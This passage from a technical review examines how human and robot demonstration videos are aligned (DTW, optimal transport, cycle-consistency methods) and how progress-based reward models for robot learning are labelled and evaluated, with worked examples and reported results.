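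Replacing the formula with a trained model may not remove the dependence on order. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models that estimate from images how well a robot is doing a task. The benchmark includes recordings of the same task with its parts done in different valid orders, and compares the credit a model gives each part. Even models that judged progress well struggled to give consistent credit across valid ways of doing the task.

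## Matching human and robot videos to train a policy

Matching human and robot videos can also help train a robot without a reward. Human videos are plentiful, but recordings of a robot with its actions are scarce, so several recent methods match the two and train a policy on them by supervised learning, much as in behavioural cloning. The robot's demonstrations already exist before the matching begins, so no learner can exploit a flaw in the distance by turning back early. A mistaken match still does harm because it pairs a human frame with a robot action from another part of the task.

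### The cost of a wrong pair

Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *ImMimic*, convert the pose of a person's hand in each frame into a pose for the robot. They then use DTW to match human frame $t$ with robot frame $t'$ and train the policy on a blend of the two:

$$z^{\text{mix}} = \alpha z^h_t + (1-\alpha) z^r_{t'}, \qquad a^{\text{mix}} = \alpha a^h_t + (1-\alpha) a^r_{t'}$$

Here $z$ is the policy's input (image features and the current pose), $a$ is the next few actions, and $\alpha$ falls during training, so the blend moves from human to robot. If frame $t$ shows a hand closing on a spatula and frame $t'$ shows the robot already lifting one, the blend trains the policy to start lifting with its gripper half closed.

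The team tested this with five robot demonstrations and 100 human ones per task, and gave each policy ten attempts. In one task, a robot had to flip a bagel with a spatula. With a five-fingered hand, a policy trained on both kinds of recording without pairing succeeded 9 times. Random pairs reduced this to 5, one fewer than with no human data. Pairs that DTW chose by comparing movements gave 10. With a two-fingered gripper, random pairs again gave 5 successes and DTW gave 10. The gripper's result without pairing is uncertain because the paper reports 8 in one table and 6 in another. On a pick-and-place task, random pairs and no pairing did equally well.

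Ten attempts are too few to establish small differences, but 20 successes out of 20 against 10 out of 20 is hard to attribute to chance. DTW on image features did much worse on the bagel task, with 5 and 7 successes. Liu and colleagues attribute one failure, in which the robot looped in place, to poor matching.

### Building a human video from short clips

Human and robot video frames are hard to pair when the person does two things at once and the robot does them one after the other. *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2024) matches short clips instead. Its method, RHyME, is meant to let a robot watch one human video of several kitchen tasks and then do the same tasks. It learns from long robot demonstrations and a separate collection of short human clips, with no record of which human clip corresponds to which part of a robot demonstration.

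First, a network learns to embed human and robot videos, partly by placing frames of the same video close together when they are close in time. The algorithm then cuts a robot demonstration into segments of equal length and finds the human clip with the lowest OT cost for each segment. It joins these clips in the order of the segments to make an imagined human video of the whole demonstration. Finally, the policy learns to predict the robot's recorded actions, guided sometimes by the robot's own video and sometimes by the imagined one.

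Optimal transport (OT) doesn't penalise a human for being uniformly faster than the robot. It ignores order in time, but joining the clips in the robot's order restores most of that order. The order within each clip is still missing, so opening a drawer could match closing it. However, each embedding covers eight neighbouring images, so it should contain some information about direction.

### Three simulated demonstrators

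The researchers tested RHyME in a simulated kitchen with 580 robot demonstrations of four tasks each and more than three hours of clips in which the demonstrator was a floating sphere. In the easiest dataset, the sphere followed the path of the robot's gripper, so only its appearance differed. In the next, it moved objects differently, for example by lifting something the robot dragged. In the hardest, it did two tasks at once, as a person with two hands might.

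The comparison was with XSkill, which trains its policy only on robot videos and relies on the embedding to make human videos look similar to them. The measure is task recall, the share of tasks in the prompt video that the robot completed. The latest version of *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* gives the result for the hardest dataset, and the first version (Kedia, Dan and Choudhury, 2024) also gives results for the other two datasets.

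| Demonstrator | XSkill | RHyME |
|---|---|---|
| Looks different | 82% | 90% |
| Also moves objects differently | 42% | 72% |
| Also does two tasks at once | 1% | 53% |

The first version's abstract reports a "52% increase in task recall", which means 52 percentage points, from 1 per cent with XSkill to 53 per cent. Recall was 53 times as high, but that ratio mostly reflects how badly XSkill did. The 52-point gain was on the hardest dataset, and the gains on the others were 8 and 30 points. The latest abstract has "over 50%" instead. Each figure comes from 100 trials, but these were 20 videos tried with the last five checkpoints of a policy, so they are less informative than 100 independent tests.

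None of the datasets varied speed alone. They are better evidence about differences in method than about lateness.

### Whole clips against single frames

XSkill and RHyME differ in more than how they compare videos, because XSkill's policy never trains on anything resembling human input. A cleaner comparison keeps RHyME and replaces only its retrieval distance, OT, with one based on TCC's round trip between the two clips. This distance adds up how far the returning embeddings land from where they started. On the hardest dataset, recall was 34 per cent with the TCC distance and 53 per cent with OT. The TCC version also attempted more tasks that weren't in the video, as one would expect if retrieval had attached the wrong actions to human clips.

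A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each kitchen task has its own direction in the embedding space, at right angles to the others, and doing two tasks at once gives the average of their embeddings. The robot spends half its segment on the kettle and half on the light switch, while each human clip shows two tasks at once. With cosine distance, the OT cost is 0.29 for the clip of the kettle and light switch, 0.65 for the clip of the kettle and a drawer, and 1 for the clip of a drawer and a microwave, so OT picks the right clip.

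The round trip gives the same result for the first clip and the last. In the first, the robot's kettle frame is matched to the human's combined frame, which is equally close to the robot's kettle and light frames, so the return trip ends halfway between them. In the last, the frame showing the drawer and microwave is also equally far from both, so the return trip ends at the same point. The round trip measures whether a match is unambiguous, and here the match is equally ambiguous for the right clip and for one unrelated to the task.

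Kedia and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on 40 robot demonstrations and about 15 minutes of human clips. On new combinations of tasks, the robot attempted 83 per cent of the tasks and completed 67 per cent with RHyME, compared with 50 and 33 per cent with XSkill. There were ten such videos with three tasks each, so if the robot tried each video once, it made 25 attempts and 20 completions with RHyME, and 15 attempts and 10 completions with XSkill. With XSkill, the robot never attempted the light switch, while with RHyME it attempted it every time and completed it 9 times out of 10. That one task would account for the entire difference in attempts and nearly all of the difference in completions, so the improvement is narrower than the averages suggest. The human and robot embeddings were also furthest apart on this task, which fits the team's explanation.

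Retrieval can only use movements that are in the robot's recordings. If the robot never went from the kettle to the drawer in training, a human video of that sequence won't supply the missing movement, even if it is matched correctly.

### When the human is faster by an unknown amount

RHyME matches whole clips, but some training methods require each frame of the human clip to be matched to a moment in the robot's. In *EgoBridge*, Punamiya, Patel and colleagues (2025) say that people might be two to three times faster than a remotely controlled robot. They use DTW to compare human and robot movements with the same number of steps. If the human is much faster, the two movements cover different amounts of the task, but ordinary DTW still has to match their last frames.

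In the line example, the slow learner's first five frames are at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the demonstrator's are at 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. The best DTW match has a total distance of 7, and 4 of that comes from matching the learner's arrival at the object with the demonstrator's return home. Slowing down the human recording beforehand would avoid this, but the designer would need to know by how much.

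Liu and Song (2026), in *BATCH*, use subsequence DTW, which relaxes the condition on the end points. Every frame of the robot's clip must have a match, in order, but the match can start and finish anywhere in the human recording. If $D(L,j)$ is the lowest cost of matching all $L$ robot frames to a human stretch that ends at frame $j$, the algorithm chooses

$$j^* = \arg\min_j D(L,j)$$

and traces the match back from there. On the line it can stop at the demonstrator's third frame, which lowers the cost from 7 to 2. In a reward, the same freedom would let a learner score well by standing still, as with the moving DTW window, but a recorded demonstration can't exploit it.

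### Repeated actions and frames without a match

Subsequence DTW needs an embedding in which corresponding frames are close together. Liu and Song train theirs with generalised temporal cycle consistency (GTCC). *Learning to Predict Activity Progress by Self-Supervised Video Alignment* (Donahue and Elhamifar, 2024) introduced GTCC to fix two problems with TCC.

One problem is repetition. If a person gives chest compressions three times in a video, a frame of compressions has several good matches, and TCC averages them into one neighbour that may resemble none of them. GTCC fits a mixture of bell curves to the matching weights $\alpha_j$ over the frames $v_j$ of the other video:

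$$\alpha_j \approx \sum_k \psi_k\, p^{(k)}_j, \qquad \tilde v^{(k)} = \sum_j p^{(k)}_j v_j$$

Each curve $p^{(k)}$ covers one plausible moment and produces its own neighbour $\tilde v^{(k)}$, with a weight $\psi_k$. The algorithm matches each neighbour back to the original video separately and counts only the matches near the original frame, so it does not treat a match to another repetition as an error.

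The other problem is that some frames have no counterpart, such as those in which someone answers the phone while making coffee. A small network estimates the probability $q$ that a frame has no match in the other video, and the loss becomes

$$(1-q)\,\ell + \frac{q}{\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the weighted error of the return trips. A frame with a match lowers the loss by returning accurately, and one without a match lowers it by returning badly.

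Donahue and Elhamifar measured alignment error on two collections of everyday videos with repetitions and interruptions. TCC's errors were 21.5 on the first collection and 28.0 on the second, and GTCC reduced them to 13.3 and 18.9. Without the term for unmatched frames, GTCC's errors were 24.3 and 27.9, so the whole improvement depended on that term. Allowing several neighbours made little difference on the first collection and a moderate one on the second.

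GTCC's tolerance is a drawback on the line because, unlike TCC, it can accept an embedding that records only position. DTW then has to determine whether the agent is on its way out or back. Liu and Song's network takes several consecutive frames as input, which should make the direction visible.

### Matching by time and by content on the same videos

BATCH directly measures how well time identifies corresponding frames, which the studies of rewards did not do. In one task, a robot arm or a person repeatedly moves an object into a container. Each recording contains six or seven repetitions of a four-phase cycle, and the person performs a cycle about twice as fast as the robot. In the other task, two robot arms or two human hands place a cup on a saucer in three phases, and the person is 3.4 times as fast as the robot.

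Liu and Song labelled the phases and compared several ways of matching 10 robot demonstrations per scenario to human recordings. Overlap is the share of matched frames that belong to the same phase. Progress error is finer. It gives a frame $f$ in phase $m$ of $K$, counting phases from 0, the value

$$p(f) = \frac{1}{K}\left(m + \frac{f-s_m}{e_m-s_m+1}\right)$$

where $s_m$ and $e_m$ are the phase's first and last frames, and averages the difference in $p$ between matched frames. The table shows overlap first and progress error second. In-domain human recordings come from the same setting as the robot's, and out-of-domain ones from scenes with other objects or backgrounds.

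| Recordings | Proportional mapping | GTCC, rigid sliding | GTCC with DTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container, in domain | 34.9%, 0.194 | 61.8%, 0.080 | 69.0%, 0.061 |
| Container, out of domain | 25.5%, 0.218 | 24.7%, 0.231 | 57.8%, 0.098 |
| Cup, in domain | 32.5%, 0.217 | 61.9%, 0.092 | 64.8%, 0.088 |
| Cup, out of domain | 60.4%, 0.139 | 70.8%, 0.085 | 71.7%, 0.075 |

GTCC with DTW beat proportional mapping in every row, with less than half the progress error in three of the four. With four phases of equal length, random matching would give 25 per cent overlap, so matching by share of elapsed time was practically useless on the out-of-domain container videos. Repetition probably explains much of this. If the robot completes six cycles and the person seven, halfway through their recordings the robot is starting a cycle and the person is in the middle of one, even if both work at constant speeds.

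The cup task doesn't repeat, so it is a fairer test of proportional mapping. The method matched 60.4 per cent of frames correctly in one set and only 32.5 per cent in the other. The two sets must have differed in the pace within the recordings, or in where the recordings start and stop, because proportional mapping doesn't use the images and so can't be affected by appearance. Time can therefore be a tolerable guide even when one agent is several times faster, provided that both divide their time among the phases in a similar way.

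Rigid sliding uses the learned embedding to choose where in the human recording a match begins, then pairs frames from there, advancing both videos at the same rate. On the out-of-domain container videos, it did no better than proportional mapping, while DTW achieved more than twice the overlap of rigid sliding. In the other rows, DTW added 1 to 7 points. Differences in speed alone don't explain this pattern, since DTW helped least on the cup task, where the speeds differed most.

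Matching by content can also be worse than matching by time. When Liu and Song ran DTW on features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, overlap on the out-of-domain cup videos was 22.1 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for proportional mapping. DTW on hand and gripper positions alone worked well on the cup task, with overlaps of 70.4 and 67.1 per cent, but poorly on the container task. So *ImMimic*'s preference for matching by movement rather than images doesn't hold for every task.

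These are only two tasks, and even the best visual method put between 28 and 42 per cent of frames in the wrong phase. Some of these errors may be harmless because they fall close to the boundary between phases, but a small error around a grasp could matter a great deal, since it can pair an open gripper with a closed hand. Neither measure distinguishes harmless errors from serious ones.

### What the pairs did for the policies

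To test whether alignment helps a robot act, Liu and Song trained a model to predict future video and actions together. They trained it first on robot demonstrations, then on pairs chosen by GTCC and DTW. Half of this second stage was ordinary training on human and robot recordings. In the other half, called style transfer, the model was given a human clip and had to predict the matching robot video. Mistaken pairs probably cause most of their harm in style transfer, because in ordinary training the model predicts each agent's future separately.

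The tests used objects and settings that appeared in the human recordings but not in the robot's. In the container task, the robot had 20 runs of 60 seconds each and earned a point for each completed step. The cup task had 30 runs, each counted as a success or failure. Averaged across the two tasks, the full method did 45 per cent better than a model trained on both kinds of recording without style transfer, and 138 per cent better than the robot-only model. These are relative gains, unlike RHyME's absolute gain of 52 points.

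Replacing the aligned pairs with random ones lowered performance on both tasks. This supports the claim that correspondence matters, but random pairing is a weak baseline. Liu and Song trained no policy on proportionally mapped pairs, so the experiments don't show how many of the robot's successes depended on matching by content instead of time. They expect their alignment to work less well when the human and robot use different strategies or do the steps in a different order.

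## Elapsed time as a label for task progress

When Liu and Song matched human and robot videos, the elapsed fraction of a video was often a poor indicator of the task's phase. Many reward models still use that fraction as their training label for progress, so frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames is labelled $g_t = t/T$. The reward is the trained network's estimate of progress, or the increase in that estimate over a short interval. XIRL's embedding also learned to recognise progress, but through TCC and without labels.

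A slow robot can still earn the full reward, but the labels are consistent across demonstrations only if every demonstrator reached each stage after the same fraction of their total time.

### Two demonstrations with different labels

Suppose two demonstrators move along the line from 0, touch the object at 4, and return. The first passes through 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. The second goes out at the same speed but returns at half that speed, passing through 0, 2, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. If we number the frames from 0 and divide each number by that of the last frame, touching the object is labelled 2/4 in the first recording and 2/6 in the second. A network that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average of the labels it has seen for a state.

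| Moment | Steady demonstrator | Slow on the way home | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2, going out | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Touching the object | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Position 3, coming home | not recorded | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Position 2, coming home | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Position 1, coming home | not recorded | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Home again | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The averaging does little harm here because predicted progress still rises throughout the task, so a learner of any speed does better by continuing than by stopping.

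A pause can break this pattern. If the steady demonstrator waits four steps before moving, the labels rise from 0 to 0.50 during the wait, and touching the object is labeled 0.75. The average label for touching is then 0.54, while position 3 on the way home, which only the other demonstrator recorded, stays at 0.50. Predicted progress therefore falls as the learner starts for home. Later rewards outweigh this small drop unless discounting is heavy. If the steady demonstrator instead waits four steps at the end, touching the object is labeled only 0.25, and arriving home is labeled 0.50 even though the task is done.

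The labels are more harmful when the image doesn't show whether the agent has touched the object. Without the pause, a network given only position predicts 0.50 at home, 0.46 at position 2 and 0.42 at the object, so the reward falls as the learner approaches the object. It predicts 0.83 at position 1, because the only demonstrator recorded there was nearly finished. The learner therefore maximises its reward by moving one unit and staying there.

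Zhao, Shi and colleagues point out another problem in *UR-VC* (2026). Some methods judge an action by how much progress follows over the next $H$ frames. With elapsed time as the label, this is

$$g_{t+H} - g_t = \frac{H}{T}$$

for every action in a recording. One of their recordings shows a robot smoothing a garment, losing its grip and wrinkling the cloth again. The labels give the slip as much credit as the smoothing.

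Labelling progress by elapsed time is still common. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) describes a model that learns from normalised time, and *Event2Reward* (2026) labels successful recordings by elapsed time as a "numerical proxy for progress". In TimeRewarder, Liu and colleagues label each pair of frames with the time between them divided by the length of the video. In the line example, the trip from home to the object would again get 0.50 in one recording and 0.33 in the other.

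### Fixing the labels at stage boundaries

When folding a T-shirt, the flattening phase may take one motion or many, depending on how the shirt lands. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) say in *SARM* that a fully flattened shirt can therefore get a frame-index label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. They correct this by dividing the task into subtasks and giving each subtask boundary the same label in every recording.

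Annotators watch each recording and mark where each subtask starts and ends. A program then calculates the average share of time that subtask $k$ takes over $M$ recordings:

$$\bar\alpha_k = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{L_{1,k}}{T_1} + \dots + \frac{L_{M,k}}{T_M}\right)$$

Here $L_{i,k}$ is the length of the subtask in recording $i$, and $T_i$ is the length of the whole recording. If subtask $k$ runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, a frame $t$ within it gets the label

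$$y_t = \sum_{j<k} \bar\alpha_j + \bar\alpha_k\, \frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}$$

In one set of recordings, grabbing the shirt, moving it to the centre and flattening it took an average of 5, 5 and 25 per cent of the time. The end of flattening therefore always gets a progress label of 0.35.

On the line, the natural subtasks are going out and coming home. Going out takes half of one demonstration and a third of the other, which averages to 0.42, so touching the object is labeled 0.42 in both. The network trained on frame numbers predicted the same value, but only as a compromise between contradictory labels. Position 2 on the way home is now also labeled the same in both demonstrations, at 0.71, because each demonstrator keeps a steady pace within a subtask.

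Between subtask boundaries, the labels still depend on elapsed time. If a demonstrator waits four steps before setting out, position 2 is labelled five sixths of the way through the outward subtask instead of halfway. The distortion can't spread to the next subtask, but one subtask can take up much of the progress scale. Folding alone takes up 55 per cent of it in the same shirt recordings.

SARM predicts the two parts of the label with separate networks. One estimates which subtask the robot is in, and the other uses that estimate to predict how far through the subtask it is. Both receive the first image of the episode and eight others taken a second apart. Pace can affect these predictions too, because a robot at half speed shows half as much movement in those eight images.

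### Folding shirts with two kinds of reward

To test the reward, Chen and colleagues used it to select training data for behavioural cloning. They had 200 hours of people folding T-shirts by controlling a pair of robot arms, and the quality varied widely. For each short run of actions, the reward model estimated how much progress followed. Runs followed by a large gain got full weight in training, those followed by a smaller gain got less, and those followed by a loss got none.

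The researchers compared SARM with ReWiND, an earlier reward model that learns from frame-index labels. ReWiND also trains on recordings with some frames played backwards, so it learns that progress can fall. SARM borrows this technique. In each condition, the researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained robot policy and gave it 12 attempts from a flattened shirt and 12 from a crumpled one.

| Training data | From flattened | From crumpled |
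|---|---|---|
| All recordings, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only recordings under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All recordings, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All recordings, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Over both starting positions, SARM's policy succeeded 18 times out of 24 and ReWiND's 9 times, a difference that is probably not due to chance. From a flattened shirt, ReWiND's result was close to that of discarding long recordings. A perfect predictor of frame-index labels would have much the same effect as discarding them, because it would estimate the same gain for every run of 25 actions in a recording, 25 frames divided by the recording's length. With the researchers' threshold, every part of a recording shorter than about 83 seconds would get full weight, including the fumbles.

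The reward models also sorted 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM got 35 right and ReWiND 27. On a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, the scores were 30 and 28, which fits the argument that frame numbers do less harm when recordings have less time to diverge.

However, SARM differs from ReWiND in its networks as well as its labels, and the researchers didn't train SARM's networks on frame numbers. The results support the whole method but don't show how much of the gain came from the labels.

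### Labels without annotators

SARM's shirt model needed about 700 annotated recordings. Zhao and colleagues' method, UR-VC, tries to repair elapsed-time labels without annotation. For each frame $i$, it looks in every other recording for the frame that looks most similar, discards poor matches and averages the labels of the rest:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{e} g_{m(i,e)}$$

where the sum runs over the $n_i$ recordings with a good match, and $m(i,e)$ is the matching frame in recording $e$. With only the two demonstrations on the line, this would merely swap 0.50 and 0.33. With many recordings, both labels would move towards the average, provided that the pauses and speeds vary independently.

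On 150 recordings of robots flattening and folding cloth, 98 per cent of frames had a good match. The corrected labels showed a loss of progress at 13.4 per cent of frames, whereas the original labels could show none. But to avoid confusing distant stages, the method accepts only matches whose original labels are within 0.3 of the frame's own. If flattened shirts have labels from 0.2 to 0.8, a frame at 0.2 can be matched only with those up to 0.5, and its corrected label will probably still be too low. Zhao and colleagues report a "positive trend" in the success of a robot policy trained with the corrected labels.

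Software can also find the stages. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, give a vision-language model a description of the task and 30 successful videos, and it divides each video into $K$ stages. A smaller network learns to recognise the stages during training, and another estimates progress within the current one. Until the robot succeeds, its reward is

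$$R_t = \frac{k_t + p_t}{K}$$

where $k_t$ is the number of the current stage, starting from 0, and $p_t$ is progress within it, from 0 to 1. Success earns 1. *ProgressCompass* (2026) uses an equivalent definition of progress. Each stage is worth the same amount however long it takes, so touching the object on the line would get 0.50 in both recordings. Within a stage, though, the training label for $p_t$ is again the share of the stage's frames that have elapsed.

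Simulated robots learned from scratch using this reward, which is a harder test than selecting recordings because a robot can find behaviour that the reward overvalues. On all 14 tasks, they did better than robots trained with either of two rewards that measure similarity to a goal image. They succeeded about as often as robots trained with a hand-written reward at pulling a cube (95.9 per cent against 95.5) and pushing one (94.3 against 93.1), but less often at picking one up (63.2 against 96.1).

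In two further tasks, Yang and colleagues removed the stages and kept a single estimate of progress for the whole task, and the final success rate fell. Keeping the stages but removing progress within them made learning slower and more erratic. These results are better evidence for stages than the shirt comparison, though they cover only two tasks.

The stage detector needed a separate network to check that the gripper held the object. Without that check, the reward moved on to the next stage too early, and the robot often moved to the target with an empty gripper. The arm that swept the basketball out of view had failed in much the same way. Misidentifying a stage can be worse than an error in timing, because it rewards the robot for a whole step it hasn't done.

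### A shared vocabulary of actions

SARM needs new annotations for every task. In its sequel, *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use 21 action primitives that recur across tasks, such as picking, placing, folding and wiping, plus a class for everything else. They trained a detector on three hours of recordings for each of the 22 classes. The detector identifies what the robot is doing, and a second model uses that to predict how much of the task remains.

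The training label for that prediction is

$$r_t^* = -\frac{T-t}{T} = \frac{t}{T} - 1$$

which is elapsed time over the whole episode again, shifted down by 1. SARM2 uses stages to inform the prediction but no longer to correct the label. On the line, touching the object would get −0.50 in one recording and −0.67 in the other. A primitive also doesn't fix the position in the task by itself, since a robot clearing eight plates performs the same pick and place eight times.

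On held-out demonstrations of ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020, which is 44 per cent lower than ReWiND's 0.036. A version of SARM2 without the stage detector had an error of 0.034. The abstract's figure of an 80 per cent reduction over the strongest baselines applies only to the comparison with two general-purpose models that were not trained on these tasks. If the test labels were also elapsed time, as seems likely, a low error shows only that the model is good at estimating how far through a recording a frame is.

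The policy results are more informative. For each reward, a robot started from the same policy and practised folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard over three rounds.

| Reward during practice | Shorts, flat | Shorts, crumpled | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Success or failure only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Fine-tuned general model | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
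| SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

The researchers also fine-tuned the reward model on human labels. Before the practice rounds, people divided about 100 robot attempts into segments, labelled each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake, and added a final progress value. This took two to three hours per task. The general-purpose model had the same attempts to learn from, so the extra labels alone don't explain SARM2's lead, but the success rates reflect a reward trained on human labels as well as elapsed time.

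The detector identified the primitive correctly in 85 per cent of frames on average. It was correct in over 96 per cent on both tasks used for practice, but in only 71 per cent on setting a table and 58 per cent on putting away an umbrella. No test has shown how well a robot would learn from the reward when the detector is that unreliable.

### A closed drawer with nothing in it

Estimated progress can be high even when an earlier step is missing. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to open a drawer, put an object inside and close it. If the robot closes the drawer without the object, the last image looks like success. Ordered coverage would lower the reward for this if an earlier frame of the demonstration showed the object going in. *RoboLongR* instead trains the reward model to recognise steps in the wrong order.

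It cuts a successful recording into segments, at first of equal length, and swaps two neighbouring ones, so that the drawer closes before the object arrives. Labels before the swap stay the same, and all later labels become 0. The network has a memory of earlier parts of the episode, because a single image can't show whether a step was missed. In the first round of training, the normal labels are $(t/T)^2$, which would give the moment of touching the object on the line a label of 0.25 in one recording and 0.11 in the other. A second round uses the model's rescaled predictions as labels and cuts the recordings where predicted progress changes abruptly.

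The researchers trained the reward model on 88 simulated tasks and real robot recordings, then tested it on 18 other long tasks. Policies that copied 20 demonstrations per task succeeded 7.8 per cent of the time on average. Further practice raised the average to 22.6 per cent with ReWiND's reward and 31.8 per cent with RoboLongR's. Without the swapped segments, RoboLongR's figure was 24.3 per cent, so most of its lead over ReWiND seems to depend on them. On four real tasks, policies trained with RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts, compared with 10 for ReWiND.

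A separate test compared correct recordings with versions that had segments swapped. RoboLongR gave the correct recording a higher average reward in 90 per cent of pairs, while ReWiND did so in 55 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Some swaps were of a kind RoboLongR had trained on, and it could also have used the visible jump that a cut between segments can leave. The jump probably isn't the main cue, though, because replacing a segment with the same step from another recording lowered the reward by only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for a swap.

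RoboLongR uses its progress estimate as the reward at every step, and the episode ends on success without a bonus. The researchers acknowledge that this can favour a long, unfinished attempt. If a robot could hold its estimated progress at 0.9 for the remaining 400 steps of an episode, it would receive a total reward of about 88 under their discount factor of 0.99, compared with about 1 for finishing on the next step. They partly counter this by lowering the reward for an entire attempt after three high-scoring failures in a row, which also penalises whatever the robot did correctly. Rewarding the rise in progress instead of its level would remove most of the incentive to delay finishing.

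### Stages that are skipped, undone or reordered

A fixed list of stages fits some recordings badly. SARM's annotators discarded any recording that lacked part of the sequence, and its researchers left recordings with serious mistakes out of the reward model's training. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both kinds. Its labels, like SARM's, give each stage a fixed share of progress. If a parcel is already in the centre of the table, the recording starts with credit for moving it there. During a marked error, such as a dropped bottle, the label falls no faster than it had been rising, then climbs again to the end of the stage.

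Within a stage, these labels also rise evenly with time, except during errors. The rate at which they decline during an error is a convention too, since a falling bottle can undo a minute's work in an instant. Still, the labels give the model real mistakes to learn from, whereas ReWiND and SARM mostly rely on successful recordings played backwards.

Their model also predicts a probability for each level of progress instead of a single average. A frame at position 2 on the line could mean progress of 0.21 or 0.71, and the average of 0.46 fits neither. The model chooses the probability peak closest to its previous estimate. On the line, this rule would give the wrong answer on the way home, because the estimate at the object is 0.42, which is closer to 0.21 than to 0.71. The model's memory of earlier images would have to rule out the lower peak. Wang and colleagues report that their model tracks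 progress more accurately than SARM.

None of these methods accounts for steps that can be done in any order. Yang and colleagues say that their reward suits tasks whose stages follow a consistent order and adapts less well when the order can vary. RoboLongR's training can directly penalise valid orders. If a demonstrator puts a plate on the table before a glass, swapping the two segments still shows a valid way to set the table, but the labels after the swap are 0. RoboLongR beat ReWiND by 14.2 percentage points on tasks with strict prerequisites and by 4.2 on tasks with a more flexible order. The smaller lead is consistent with some of the swapped recordings being valid, though the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways.
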